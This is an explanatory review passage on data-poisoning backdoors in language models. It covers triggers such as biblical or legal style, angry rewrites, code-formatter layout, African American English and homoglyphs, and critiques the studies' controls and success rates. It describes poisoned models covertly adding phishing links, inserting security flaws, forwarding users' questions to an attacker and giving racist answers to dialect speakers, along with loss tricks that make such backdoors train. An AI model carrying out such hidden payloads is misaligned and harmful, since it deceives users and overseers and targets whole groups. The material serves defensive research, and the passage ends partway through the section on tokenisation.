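| Trigger in film reviews | Attack success rate | Texts whose sentiment matched the label | Poisoned texts that readers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening clause, from SCPN | 80.6% | 17.7% | 37.9% |
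| Full biblical style, from a language model | 99.6% | 86.7% | 36.4% |
| Old-fashioned diction | 99.7% | 93.3% | 45.0% |
| Short, choppy sentences | 99.8% | 100% | 64.3% |
| Conversational tone | 83.3% | 100% | 76.4% |
| Plain paraphrase, no style requested | 10.9% | 100% | 93.6% |

Single attributes were harder to spot than the full biblical style and worked about as well, except for conversational tone. Readers still caught 24% to 55% of the poisoned texts, depending on the attribute. But these readers had practised on similar texts, and half the texts on every page were poisoned, so someone checking a real dataset at a 5% poisoning rate would probably miss more. The percentages are also rough, because each attack supplied only 20 texts per task.

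The students did much better on restructured sentences than the annotators in *Hidden Killer*, who almost never identified them. Those annotators had to judge whether each text was written by a human or altered by a machine, and 160 of their 200 texts were ordinary. Both founding papers also supported their claims of stealth with automatic measures such as perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. You and Lowd found that automatic scores often didn't match readers' judgments. Reviews with an irrelevant sentence inserted in the middle scored highest on one measure of paraphrase quality, but readers spotted them 78% of the time.

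Fewer than one in five reviews restructured by SCPN expressed the sentiment of their label, compared with 93% of untouched reviews. The attack was designed to use correct labels, but SCPN garbled so many reviews that it in effect flipped their labels. This may explain part of the attack's success.

### The style or the software?

This kind of damage raises a doubt about all the early results. SCPN turned a comment that a film was a harmless diversion into a conditional sentence that made no sense. STRAP had similar problems. In a separate experiment on unpoisoned classifiers, Qi and colleagues collected 200 restyled film reviews that had fooled a classifier, and human judges found that only 49.5% kept their original sentiment. The share that kept their sentiment is probably higher among all restyled reviews, since a review whose meaning has changed is more likely to "fool" a classifier.

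The classifiers may also have learned to detect artifacts of the rewriting program instead of the style. All of the poisoned examples and none of the clean ones had gone through that program, so learning either one would have given the same low loss.

Other attacks deliberately use such habits as the trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, built a trigger from the subtle differences between machine-generated and natural text. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* uses rewriting by a generative model as its trigger, and describes an earlier attack that used Google Translate to translate text into another language and back.

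The results in *Hidden Killer* suggest that something similar happened there. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with six sentence structures, the most common of which already occurred in 32% of ordinary film reviews. A classifier that reacted to this structure alone would have labelled roughly a third of the ordinary negative reviews positive, lowering its clean accuracy by about 16 points. With this structure, the attack succeeded 88.9% of the time, and clean accuracy was less than four points lower than with the rarest structure. The classifier must have relied largely on something else, most likely traces of SCPN.

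In another experiment, they put triggered reviews through SCPN a second time, converting them to the common structure, and the success rate on BERT fell from 98% to 62%. Traces of SCPN should have survived the second pass, so the classifier had probably learned something about structure as well. This evidence is imperfect, because the extra rewriting also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by nearly 12 points.

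You and Lowd's plain paraphrases are a better control, because the same language model rewrote film reviews both in biblical style and with no style requested. If the classifier had learned only to recognise the model's writing, both versions should have worked as triggers. But the biblical version succeeded 99.6% of the time and the plain one 10.9%, not far above the classifier's normal error rate of about 7%. The difference came from the style, or at least from something that accompanied the request for it. This doesn't show that style caused the 2021 results, which came from cruder software. The finding may also hold only for clean-label attacks, since flipped labels push a classifier much harder to pick up even faint differences between poisoned and clean text.

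A tester can separate the two explanations by varying the style and the software independently:

| Restyled negative review | If the classifier learned the style | If it learned the software's habits |
|---|---|---|
| Biblical, written by a person | Positive | Negative |
| Biblical, from different software | Positive | Negative, unless the two programs share habits |
| Plain English, from the original software | Negative | Positive |

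The person should rewrite the same reviews rather than use real scripture, which differs from film reviews in subject as well as style. An unpoisoned classifier should also classify all three sets, to show how many of the wrong answers are unrelated to the backdoor.

The selection test in *Mind the Style of Text!* compared restyled reviews with human originals, so a style could rank highest because STRAP left especially strong traces when producing it. A fairer test would have compared the restyled reviews with STRAP's own neutral paraphrases, which would have carried many of the same traces.

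## Style triggers in generative language models

Style triggers are harder to train in generative models than in text classifiers because the payload is a smaller part of the output. A classifier's payload is the single label it outputs, while a generative model may write several hundred tokens with a payload of perhaps one sentence at the end. Wei and colleagues, who call their attack BadStyle, measured this problem and found a partial remedy.

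### A short payload in a long answer

A generative model generates one token at a time, and ordinary fine-tuning averages the loss over every token in the answer. If an attacker takes a 285-token answer and adds a 15-token sentence containing a link, the payload accounts for only 5% of the tokens in that average.

The useful signal is weaker still. The added sentence is the same in every poisoned example, so once the model has written its first word, the rest is easy to predict whatever the style of the question. The trigger matters only at the end of the normal answer, where the model either stops or starts the payload. Suppose that 20% of the examples are poisoned and that the model ignores style. The best it can do at that point is to give stopping a probability of 80% and the payload 20%, for an average loss of

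0.8 × (−log 0.8) + 0.2 × (−log 0.2) = 0.50

A model that had learned the trigger perfectly would reduce this to almost zero. But averaged over 300 tokens, the reduction is less than 0.002, compared with 0.59 for the sentiment classifier in the invented example above. If the model that ignores style always picks the most likely token, it never adds the link.

Wei and colleagues added two terms to the loss. The first averages the loss over the payload tokens alone, so a long answer no longer dilutes their contribution. In the example above, the decisive first token makes up a fifteenth of this term, but only one three-hundredth of the ordinary loss. The second term penalises the model for giving the payload a high probability after an ordinary question. Only an attacker who controls the training program can add these terms, as with the extra loss in the biblical attack on classifiers.

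The researchers tested six styles on seven models, but fine-tuned only four of them, which had 7 to 14 billion weights and were released between 2023 and 2025. They used 500 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, with a poisoning rate of 20%. The payload was a sentence inviting the reader to visit a website. This is not unsafe advice, though a real attacker could link to a phishing page. The table shows attack success rates on 200 test instructions.

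| Trigger style | LLaMA-3.1, ordinary loss | LLaMA-3.1, added terms | Other three models, ordinary loss | Other three models, added terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical | 50.5% | 96.0% | 69.0–92.5% | 93.0–96.5% |
| Poetry | 10.5% | 73.5% | 84.5–92.0% | 92.5–97.0% |
| Shakespearean | 11.0% | 94.0% | 74.5–81.5% | 95.0–96.5% |
| Informal | 8.0% | 90.5% | 59.0–69.0% | 73.0–85.5% |
| Legal | 2.0% | 63.0% | 58.0–70.5% | 82.5–99.5% |
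| Step-by-step ("Structure") | 1.5% | 94.0% | 64.5–86.5% | 90.0–99.5% |

The added terms raised success by about 30 percentage points on average, and by 92.5 points for the step-by-step style on LLaMA-3.1. But dilution can't fully explain the early failures, because a meaningless two-letter word worked on LLaMA-3.1 98.5% of the time with the same payload and the ordinary loss. The weak signal was enough for an easily recognised trigger, but often not for a style.

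The results also vary from one training run to the next. In a later test, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned each combination of model and trigger ten times. On LLaMA-3.1, success averaged 68% for biblical style and 49% for informal style, well below the 96% and 90.5% in the table. The step-by-step style still averaged 92%, so these runs probably included the added terms.

As with the classifiers, the models might have learned to recognise machine rewriting rather than a style. Wei and colleagues also tried plain paraphrases by GPT-3.5 as a trigger. With the added terms, these worked 17% of the time on LLaMA-3.1 and 45.5% to 60.5% on the other three models. Style therefore seems to make the trigger considerably more effective, but rewriting alone can serve as a partial trigger. The comparison is less controlled than You and Lowd's, because LLaMA-3.1 wrote the styled versions and GPT-3.5 wrote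 the plain ones.

### Ten thousand ordinary tickets

Someone who uploads a poisoned model doesn't know where people will use it, so Wei and colleagues tested the models they had fine-tuned on Alpaca with customer-support tickets, 200 in the trigger style and 200 ordinary ones. The last column of the table below converts the false activation rates into the number of unwanted links in replies to 10,000 ordinary tickets.

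| Trigger style | Model | Attack success rate | False activation rate | Links in 10,000 ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | DeepSeek-14B | 98.0% | 0.5% | 50 |
| Biblical | Mistral | 100% | 1.0% | 100 |
| Biblical | LLaMA-3.1 | 100% | 2.5% | 250 |
| Legal | Mistral | 88.0% | 11.0% | 1,100 |
| Step-by-step | DeepSeek-14B | 95.0% | 36.5% | 3,650 |
| Legal | LLaMA-3.1 | 90.0% | 73.5% | 7,350 |

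Biblical style was the most reliable trigger, with at least 97% success and at most 2.5% false activation on all four models. Even 2.5% is high for an attack meant to stay hidden, because at that rate an employee who reads the replies to 100 ordinary tickets has a 92% chance of seeing at least one unwanted link. With legal style on LLaMA-3.1, the chance is 98% after three replies. These figures are approximate, since 2.5% of 200 tickets is only five, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.8% and 5.7%.

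Legal style falsely triggered the backdoor on 11% to 73.5% of ordinary tickets, depending on the model, most likely because people often write to companies in formal, careful English that resembles legal English. On LLaMA-3.1, the rate was only 13% for the more varied Alpaca instructions. Using a common style as the trigger therefore exposes the backdoor, because customers keep triggering it by accident. The attacker also can't predict how often this will happen, because it depends on who writes to the system.

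Some of the 7,350 links probably have another cause. When the trigger was a fixed sentence about watching a film, LLaMA-3.1 added the link to 36.5% of ordinary tickets, though no customer would have written that sentence. The model had evidently not learned to confine the payload to triggered text. On the Alpaca test, the added loss terms raised this trigger's false activation rate from 1.5% to 19.5%, despite the penalty designed to prevent false activations.

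Stronger models may separate similar styles better. Wei and colleagues also planted the backdoor in GPT-4's system prompt, without any training. It never misfired on 200 ordinary tickets with any of the six trigger styles, and its success rate ranged from 59.5% for informal style to 91.5% for poetry. In the same test on GPT-3.5, Shakespearean style worked only 3% of the time. Both models are several generations old, and a sample of 200 can't rule out a misfire rate of 1.5%, which would mean 150 links in 10,000 replies.

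### Anger and other emotions

Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, used anger to make a model give harmful answers. The backdoor should open only when a request has violent intent and comes with an angry sentence. The attackers tamper with preference data. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, minimises

−log σ(β × (a − r))

where a is how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, r is the same for the rejected answer, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as a pulls ahead of r. If a dishonest annotator swaps the two labels on violent requests that contain an angry sentence, the same training makes harmful answers more likely. The payload here is the whole answer, so the dilution that hampered BadStyle does not arise.

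A model trained on one angry sentence may simply memorise it, so Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write about 4,700 angry sentences that varied in subject, intensity, profanity, tone and dialect, including African American English. They grouped similar sentences by their embeddings and used the most typical sentence from each group. The table gives the share of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B at a poisoning rate of 10%.

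| Trigger used in training | Violent request with a trigger from training | Violent request with a new angry sentence | Ordinary input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed word | 87.4% | 51.2% | 28.0% |
| One random angry sentence | 79.8% | 53.3% | 27.8% |
| 2,000 random angry sentences | 82.6% | 63.4% | 28.1% |
| 2,000 typical angry sentences | 86.1% | 85.6% | 28.1% |

With typical sentences, the backdoor worked equally well on angry sentences the model had never seen. It worked 86.9% of the time on angry sentences about entirely new subjects. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it worked 71.7% of the time on new sentences.

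Anger explains only part of the high harm rates, as the first row shows. A model trained on the fixed word was not taught to treat anger as a trigger, yet it gave harmful answers to 51.2% of violent requests with a new angry sentence. The poisoning may have weakened its refusals in general, or the model may never have refused reliably. Training on typical angry sentences raised that rate by about 34 percentage points. The 28% harm rate on ordinary inputs is also far too high for a hidden backdoor, and without an unpoisoned model for comparison, it is unclear how much of that rate the poisoning caused. The six models in the study had about 1 to 8 billion weights and dated from 2022 to 2024.

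This attack also puts the anger in a separate sentence and leaves the request unchanged. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* comes closer to a true style trigger, because its attack, Paraesthesia, rewrites the request. A language model restated instructions in one of four moods (hostile, cold, excited or humble) while keeping the task the same. The attack poisoned 364 of about 36,400 training instructions, or 1%. The payload was an odd but harmless fixed sentence to the effect that humanity should not dominate artificial intelligence. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on four models released in 2023 and 2024, each with about 7 billion weights.

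This required no special loss function, although the poisoning rate was a twentieth of BadStyle's. One likely reason is that the fixed sentence replaced the original answer in the poisoned examples, so the model had to choose between two entirely different answers from the first token.

The study's controls are better than those in most style attacks. For 200 instructions, the researchers compared the original, an emotional rewrite, and a second rewrite that removed the emotion. The emotional versions produced the payload 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the emotion, and the other two never did, so the model had not simply learned to detect machine rewriting.

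Another control tested the effect of typography separately from emotion. Adding capitals to neutral instructions produced the payload 3.4% of the time, repeated punctuation 5.8%, and emoji 31.0%. All three together produced it 45.3% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the full emotional rewrite. The emotional version still produced it 93.1% of the time without these features, so the model had learned more than typography. The paper concludes that such surface cues cannot trigger the backdoor alone, but 45.3% is a high rate of accidental activation for cheerful users who type this way. The test prompts were also rewritten in the same kind of way as the training examples, so messages from people who were really angry might give a different result.

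### When the victim supplies the trigger

In BadStyle, the attacker still has to send a message in the right style. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) removes this step by using the layout of computer code as the trigger. Many programmers run a formatter, a tool that arranges spacing and line breaks according to fixed rules. Of the popular Python projects that Tran and colleagues checked, 68% required contributors to follow a particular code style. When a programmer asks a coding assistant to complete a function, the assistant receives the surrounding code, already formatted. A programmer who uses the formatter the attacker chose therefore activates the backdoor with every such request, without typing anything unusual or knowing that a trigger exists.

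Each poisoned model learned to introduce one of five common security flaws into code, such as SQL injection, where a program lets a user's input alter a database command. The model first trained on about 100,000 real scripts in five formats to learn to distinguish the formats. It then trained on equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, with flawed completions for code in the trigger format and secure completions for other code.

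The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the format produced by the code formatter Yapf. The table shows how often a scanner found the intended flaw in the completed code.

| Flaw and test scripts | Poisoned model, trigger format | Poisoned model, unformatted code | Original model, trigger format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input checks, machine-written scripts | 94.9% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
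| Missing input checks, real scripts for related tasks | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Missing input checks, random real scripts | 46.8% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| SQL injection, machine-written scripts | 67.2% | 25.3% | 10.4% |
| SQL injection, real scripts for related tasks | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| SQL injection, random real scripts | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The original model rarely produced the flaws in the trigger format, so they came from a backdoor rather than an existing weakness. The attack succeeded less often on real code, especially when the script had nothing to do with the flaw. This is partly unavoidable, since a function that never uses a database offers little opportunity for SQL injection. Telling the model to avoid the flaw made no difference. For missing input checks, the flaw rate with the trigger was 94.9% with or without the instruction.

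The ordinary prompts in the comparison were unformatted, so the table does not show how often code from a different formatter would activate the backdoor. The poisoning also reduced normal performance by more than the abstract's figure of less than 5% implies. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the original model solved 85.4%, and the five poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. Tran and colleagues report that the attack also worked on models with 7, 14 and 70 billion weights, all from 2024 or early 2025.

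A common style helps the attacker here. A strange link in a reply to a customer is obvious, but a missing input check looks like an ordinary oversight and may go unnoticed for months. The backdoor can therefore activate many times a day without raising suspicion, unless the company scans its code for flaws, as the researchers did.

Ordinary content in a prompt, as well as its style, can act as a trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models that carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. One trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which an employee's own request would supply. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, 92.7% of such requests produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger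 was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to plant. The file paths in the test had not appeared in the poisoned training documents, so the model had learned a general pattern.

In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) tested a trigger closer to formatting: an instruction to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. The backdoor was meant to make the model forward the user's question to the attacker's server, but after the initial poisoning it almost never activated. The models then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. The data for this stage were clean, but the attacker's server returned correct answers, so the training rewarded the model for contacting it. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a much newer model than most in this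 field, the forwarding rate rose to about 73% on triggered questions, compared with about 7% on others.

Lai and colleagues also compared nine possible triggers on another model, Qwen3-8B. Triggers that resembled standing instructions best separated triggered questions from ordinary ones. Phrases typical of medical case notes misfired on 28% to 29% of ordinary questions, nearly as often as a backdoor with no trigger (32%).

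### How many poisoned examples it takes

Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, whereas the percentages given in most of the studies above suggest that a larger training set needs more. They trained 72 models for this comparison, and the 250 documents mentioned earlier were enough at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the additional clean data.

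The same pattern held for a more dangerous backdoor added in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They obtained similar results with GPT-3.5. Further training on clean text gradually weakened another of their backdoors, which switched the model's output from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic safety training.

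All of these triggers were fixed phrases, and later work suggests that the number of examples needed depends on what the model has to learn. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 examples for one-word triggers in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. The models' behaviour on untriggered prompts varied more when the trigger was the common word "make" than when it was "xylophone". In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a fixed-sentence backdoor in a model with 7 billion weights appeared abruptly between 640 and 832 examples. False activations peaked at 21% at around 1,000 examples and fell to 1% only at 16,000. The model learned the payload first and only later learned to confine it to the trigger. Learning to confine it to a style may well take more examples, because a style has less definite boundaries than a sentence.

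The amount of clean data can also affect how well a backdoor works when poisoned examples are sparse. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that made Qwen3-8B answer "Michael" in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the backdoor's highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even when the clean data grew to 400,000 examples. With 500, adding clean data lowered the rate once training batches averaged less than one poisoned example. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned examples were still enough for the backdoor to work, but 400 were not.

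Teaching a model to take harmful actions appears to require far more poisoned data than teaching it to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues reached a 92.7% success rate by poisoning 100 million of 100 billion tokens (0.1%), while the 250 documents in the earlier study contained about 420,000 tokens. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poisoned data to roughly that amount, the attack on their largest model still succeeded occasionally.

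The number of poisoned examples used in style-trigger attacks varies widely. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* needed only 55 emotional examples to backdoor models that sort questions into categories, and 364 for models that follow instructions. Tran and colleagues used at least 6,800 poisoned scripts for each flaw. These attacks differ in trigger, payload and training method, so the counts do not show whether the number needed for a given style stays constant as clean data and model size grow. To find out, researchers would have to keep the number of restyled examples fixed while increasing both, as Souly and colleagues did for trigger phrases.

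## African American English as a trigger for toxic output

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used African American English (AAE) as the trigger in a poisoning experiment. They tested whether a small number of racist answers to AAE questions, between 4 and 200, would teach a model to answer AAE speakers in the same way. After poisoning, some models gave much more toxic answers to AAE prompts than to the same prompts in standard English. But the results vary widely, and the design does not show whether the poisoning turned the dialect into a trigger or brought out a bias the models already had.

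### The experiment

Abbas and colleagues took their clean data from Dolly-15k, a public collection of about 15,000 instructions with answers, using either 4,000 of these or the full set. To make the poisoned data, they listed ten common stereotypes about Black Americans and had ChatGPT write questions in AAE, each with a toxic answer that expressed one of the stereotypes. They mixed these pairs into the clean data and used low-rank adapters to fine-tune four models: Llama-3.2 in two sizes, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

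They then gave each model prompts in AAE and the same prompts translated into Standard American English (SAE). Detoxify, a program that detects toxic language, scored the answers. It normally gives a number between 0 and 1, so the figures below are probably average scores multiplied by 100. Each cell shows the score for AAE prompts, then for SAE prompts.

| Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Llama, 1 billion weights | Llama, 3 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
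|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 0 | 0.60 / 0.30 | 5.30 / 0.80 | 0.95 / 0.74 | 0.99 / 0.37 |
| About 4,000 | 4 (0.1%) | 1.01 / 0.04 | 1.75 / 1.66 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 5.51 / 1.06 |
| About 4,000 | 40 (1%) | 7.99 / 1.79 | 3.42 / 1.21 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 10.78 / 9.45 |
| About 4,000 | 200 (5%) | 23.84 / 11.5 | 35.07 / 4.47 | 2.46 / 2.10 | 14.53 / 4.85 |
| 15,000 | 50 (0.33%) | 0.96 / 0.61 | 16.58 / 0.35 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 10.14 / 4.26 |
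| 15,000 | 100 (0.66%) | 4.36 / 0.56 | 1.45 / 0.49 | 0.88 / 1.18 | 12.22 / 6.27 |
| 15,000 | 200 (1.31%) | 66.1 / 7.40 | 2.43 / 1.82 | 24.1 / 1.90 | 19.95 / 0.55 |

The poisoned models scored higher on AAE than on SAE in 21 of 24 cases. The largest gap was in the smaller Llama model, which scored 66.1 on AAE and 7.40 on SAE after training on 200 poisoned examples and the full Dolly set. The larger Llama model, trained on the same data, scored only 2.43 on AAE and 1.82 on SAE. On AAE, four of the larger model's six poisoned versions, including this one, appeared less toxic than its unpoisoned version, which scored 5.30.

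Adding more poisoned examples did not reliably increase toxicity. The AAE scores of Mistral and the smaller Llama rose steadily with the number of poisoned examples added to a clean set of a given size. But the larger Llama reached 16.58 with 50 poisoned examples and fell back to 1.45 with 100, while Qwen's score hardly changed until 200 were added to the full set. Abbas and colleagues suggest that model size, context length and the way triggers generalise may interact in complex ways. Chance is a simpler explanation. The table has one score per condition and no margins of error, and Wei and colleagues found that the success of a style trigger can vary a lot between training runs.

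Two rows of the table both have 200 poisoned examples, so comparing them shows the effect of extra clean data. Going from 4,000 to 15,000 clean examples nearly tripled the smaller Llama's AAE score and cut the larger one's by 93%. Both scores should have fallen if clean data diluted the poison, or stayed about the same if only the number of poisoned examples mattered, as Souly and colleagues found for fixed phrases.

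### Claims about size and standard English

The dialect experiment offers little evidence that larger models are more vulnerable, though Abbas and colleagues concluded in the first version of the paper, from July 2025, that they may be. The larger Llama scored higher on AAE than the smaller one in three of the six poisoned conditions and lower in the other three, and the smallest model had the highest score in the table. The idea is still plausible, because Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found that vulnerability increased with size across 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights.

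The July abstract also describes toxicity on SAE prompts as comparatively unaffected. This is wrong for the smaller Llama at 5% poisoning, where the SAE score rose about 38-fold, from 0.30 to 11.5, and the AAE score rose about 40-fold. The poisoning there seems to have made the model more toxic in general, and the gap between the dialects grew roughly in proportion. Abbas and colleagues revised the abstract in October 2025. It now calls SAE "comparatively lower yet not immune" and no longer mentions a greater risk for larger models.

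The conclusion of the July version also conflicts with the design. It states that the poisoned examples had no explicit toxic content, although the description of the data calls the answers toxic. The intended meaning is probably that the answers contained stereotypes but no racial slurs, as the revised abstract says. It would be much more surprising if a model learned to produce toxic answers from harmless ones.

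GPT-4o also judged the answers to AAE prompts, picking any stereotypes each answer reflected from the list of ten and rating its bias from 1 to 5. For the larger Llama at 5% poisoning, it found stereotypes in 72% of answers. It also found them in answers with low Detoxify scores, so Abbas and colleagues conclude that toxicity detectors miss stereotypes in polite language. This is plausible, since an answer can make an insulting assumption about someone's intelligence without using a rude word.

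However, the judge's results are weak evidence about the poisoning. The judge found stereotypes in 36% of Mistral's answers both with four poisoned examples and with 200 in the smaller clean set. The published judge results include no unpoisoned models and no SAE prompts, so 36% might be the rate at which GPT-4o finds stereotypes in any model's answers to these questions. The percentages for Qwen and Mistral are all even numbers, which suggests that each came from only 50 answers. With so few answers, even the difference between the lowest figure (32%) and the highest (50%) could be due to chance.

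### The missing control

The poisoned examples differed from the clean ones in dialect, subject and the toxicity of their answers. Testing each prompt in both dialects holds the subject constant, so a gap as large as 66.1 to 7.40 is good evidence that the poisoned model reacted to the dialect. The gap does not show that the model learned this reaction from the AAE questions in the poisoned examples. Training on toxic answers of any kind might have made the model more toxic in general, and AAE prompts might then bring out more of that toxicity because of associations from pre-training. The larger Llama's scores of 5.30 and 0.80 before any poisoning suggest that such associations may exist.

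Abbas and colleagues did not run the control that would separate these explanations, which is to train a second copy of each model on the same toxic answers with the questions translated into SAE. If pairing AAE with toxic answers creates the trigger, the gap should shrink or reverse in the second copy. If AAE prompts still received the more toxic answers, the poisoned data would only have exposed an existing bias, and an attacker could do the same damage without using any AAE. Searching the training data for suspicious AAE examples would help repair the model only if the pairing created the trigger.

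The toxicity scoring may also add to the gap. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, an older classifier whose developers now recommend Detoxify as its successor, on 10,000 tweets in each dialect and found an average score of 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for SAE. Ghimire did not test Detoxify, and the tweets differed in content as well as dialect. But if Detoxify has a similar bias and the models tended to answer AAE prompts in AAE, the scoring could account for some of the smaller gaps in the table, though a twofold bias could not explain the ninefold gap in the smaller Llama.

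### A second experiment with AAE

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest is a small study, *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* (Rana, 2025). It used a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, and bad medical advice instead of stereotypes. GPT-4o scored how well the model's answers to general questions, such as how to make money quickly, agreed with human values. Before any harmful training, the scores for AAE and SAE versions of the questions were nearly identical.

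Rana then tested a version of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned on SAE questions paired with bad medical advice. This is close to the control missing from the earlier experiment. On all but a few test questions, the model gave worse answers to the SAE version than to the AAE version. Finally, Rana trained the model on about 7,000 examples, half of them AAE questions with bad advice and half SAE questions with sound advice. This model gave considerably worse answers to AAE on every test question, though three of the questions also drew some harmful answers in SAE.

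These results suggest that a model can learn to treat AAE as a trigger, because the dialect that received the worse answers changed with the training data. All the answers in the final experiment were in standard English, so the dialect of the answers could not have distorted the scores. But this model was trained on roughly 3,500 harmful AAE examples and as many SAE examples that taught it the contrast. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether 200 examples, or four, would be enough.

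Both experiments also relied on AAE written by language models. One of Rana's test questions drops the "do" from "how do I", which is a feature of AAE grammar, but it also contains slang and the spelling "somethin'". A model could learn to react to such spellings, which many people use in casual messages whatever their dialect, and fail to react to AAE in ordinary spelling. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026) found that six models systematically favoured SAE when continuing AAE text. This adds to the doubt about how well machine-written examples represent the dialect. Neither poisoning study reports testing on messages written by AAE speakers.

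There is even less research on other dialects. In their October revision, Abbas and colleagues add a Southern American dialect and report that the effect was most consistent for AAE. There seem to be no published poisoning experiments on, for example, Scottish, Indian or Nigerian English.

### When refusals disappear

Abbas and colleagues also report that the unpoisoned Llama models rejected every prompt designed to draw out harmful or racist text, while the poisoned models complied, often on the first attempt. The poisoned models also used slurs that were not in the poisoned data, which they must have learned in pre-training. The researchers think the poison weakened the safety training that normally keeps a model from using these words.

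Other research makes such a spread credible. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that harmful backdoors can damage a model's behaviour on inputs without the trigger, so it studies a harmless backdoor that switches the output from English to French.

The poison may not be the only cause, however. Abbas and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning on harmless data can remove a model's safeguards. They trained their poisoned models on thousands of ordinary Dolly examples as well, and it is unclear whether the "clean" models that refused were also trained on these examples. A fair comparison would need a copy fine-tuned on Dolly alone.

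Abbas and colleagues call the dialect an "implicit jailbreak trigger", meaning that it gets a model to do things it was trained to refuse. To support this, they would need to show that the poisoned models refused AAE prompts less often than SAE prompts, but they give no refusal counts for either. If the models stopped refusing in both dialects, the poisoning did general damage that anyone could exploit, and the dialect was not the trigger. The researchers also noticed that the models often resisted less when prompts contained the word "Black". The models may therefore have learned to react partly to the subject of the poisoned examples, which the missing control would also have helped to detect.

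### Speakers who cannot avoid the trigger

To prevent accidental activation, *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) requires a trigger that is rare in normal use, and checks candidate words against three large collections of conversations. Biblical style meets this requirement fairly well, but AAE does not, since it has more than 30 million speakers according to Wu and colleagues.

A dialect trigger would suit an attacker who wants to harm AAE speakers, because they would set it off by asking an ordinary question in their usual way and would then receive the abusive answer. In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker has to write the triggering text, for example in biblical prose. Here, as with the code-format trigger of Tran and colleagues, the attacker would not have to send the model anything after training. AAE speakers could avoid the trigger only by giving up their own way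 of writing, whereas a programmer can switch to another formatter.

Two other kinds of backdoor select their victims in a similar way. *BadLingual* (2025) uses an entire language as the trigger and, in a comparison with earlier attacks on language models, claims to be the only one that can target a specific group of people. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used one person's natural voice. They trained a speech-recognition model to transcribe anything the actor Judi Dench said as a fixed phrase, using two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech. The model produced this phrase for 90.2% of new recordings of Dench and 1.7% of recordings of other people.

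A backdoor triggered by one person's voice can also go off for similar voices. When the target was Naomi Watts, the payload appeared on 10.9% of clips from the 16 speakers whose voices were closest to hers. People whose speech shares features with AAE, including many white Southerners, would probably set off a dialect trigger in the same way.

In the hypothetical system from earlier, which answers 10,000 questions a day, the biblical trigger affected about nine answers. If 500 of the questions were in AAE, a trigger with the same 92% success rate would affect 460 answers, all to people who write in that dialect. Harm on this scale is harder to hide, but a developer who tests only in SAE could still miss most of it. At 5% poisoning, the larger Llama had a toxicity score of 4.47 on SAE prompts and 35.07 on AAE prompts. AAE speakers would then be the first to notice the problem. The developer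 also could not simply block the trigger, as might be acceptable with scripture, because that would mean refusing to serve the people the attack targeted.

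## Punctuation, look-alike characters and layout as triggers

A text's characters or arrangement can act as a trigger even when its wording stays the same. Some of these triggers are much easier to remove than a dialect or a biblical style, because a program can delete an invisible character without changing anything a reader sees. Cleaning up punctuation and layout does more damage because they often carry meaning, and the order of a text's parts is the hardest to change.

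### How words that look alike become different tokens

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives each character a number called a code point. The Latin "e" is U+0065 and the Cyrillic "е" is U+0435, but most fonts draw them identically. Such look-alikes are called homoglyphs. Unicode also has zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Some of them control whether the letters on either side are joined.

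A language model doesn't see the shapes on the screen. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens according to its code points, so three versions of "pen" that look the same can reach the model as different tokens:

| Version of "pen" | Code points | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Latin letters only | U+0070, U+0065, U+006E | pen |
| Cyrillic "е" | U+0070, U+0435, U+006E | p, Cyrillic е, n |
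| Zero-width space after "e" | U+0070, U+0065, U+200B, U+006E | pe, zero-width space, n |

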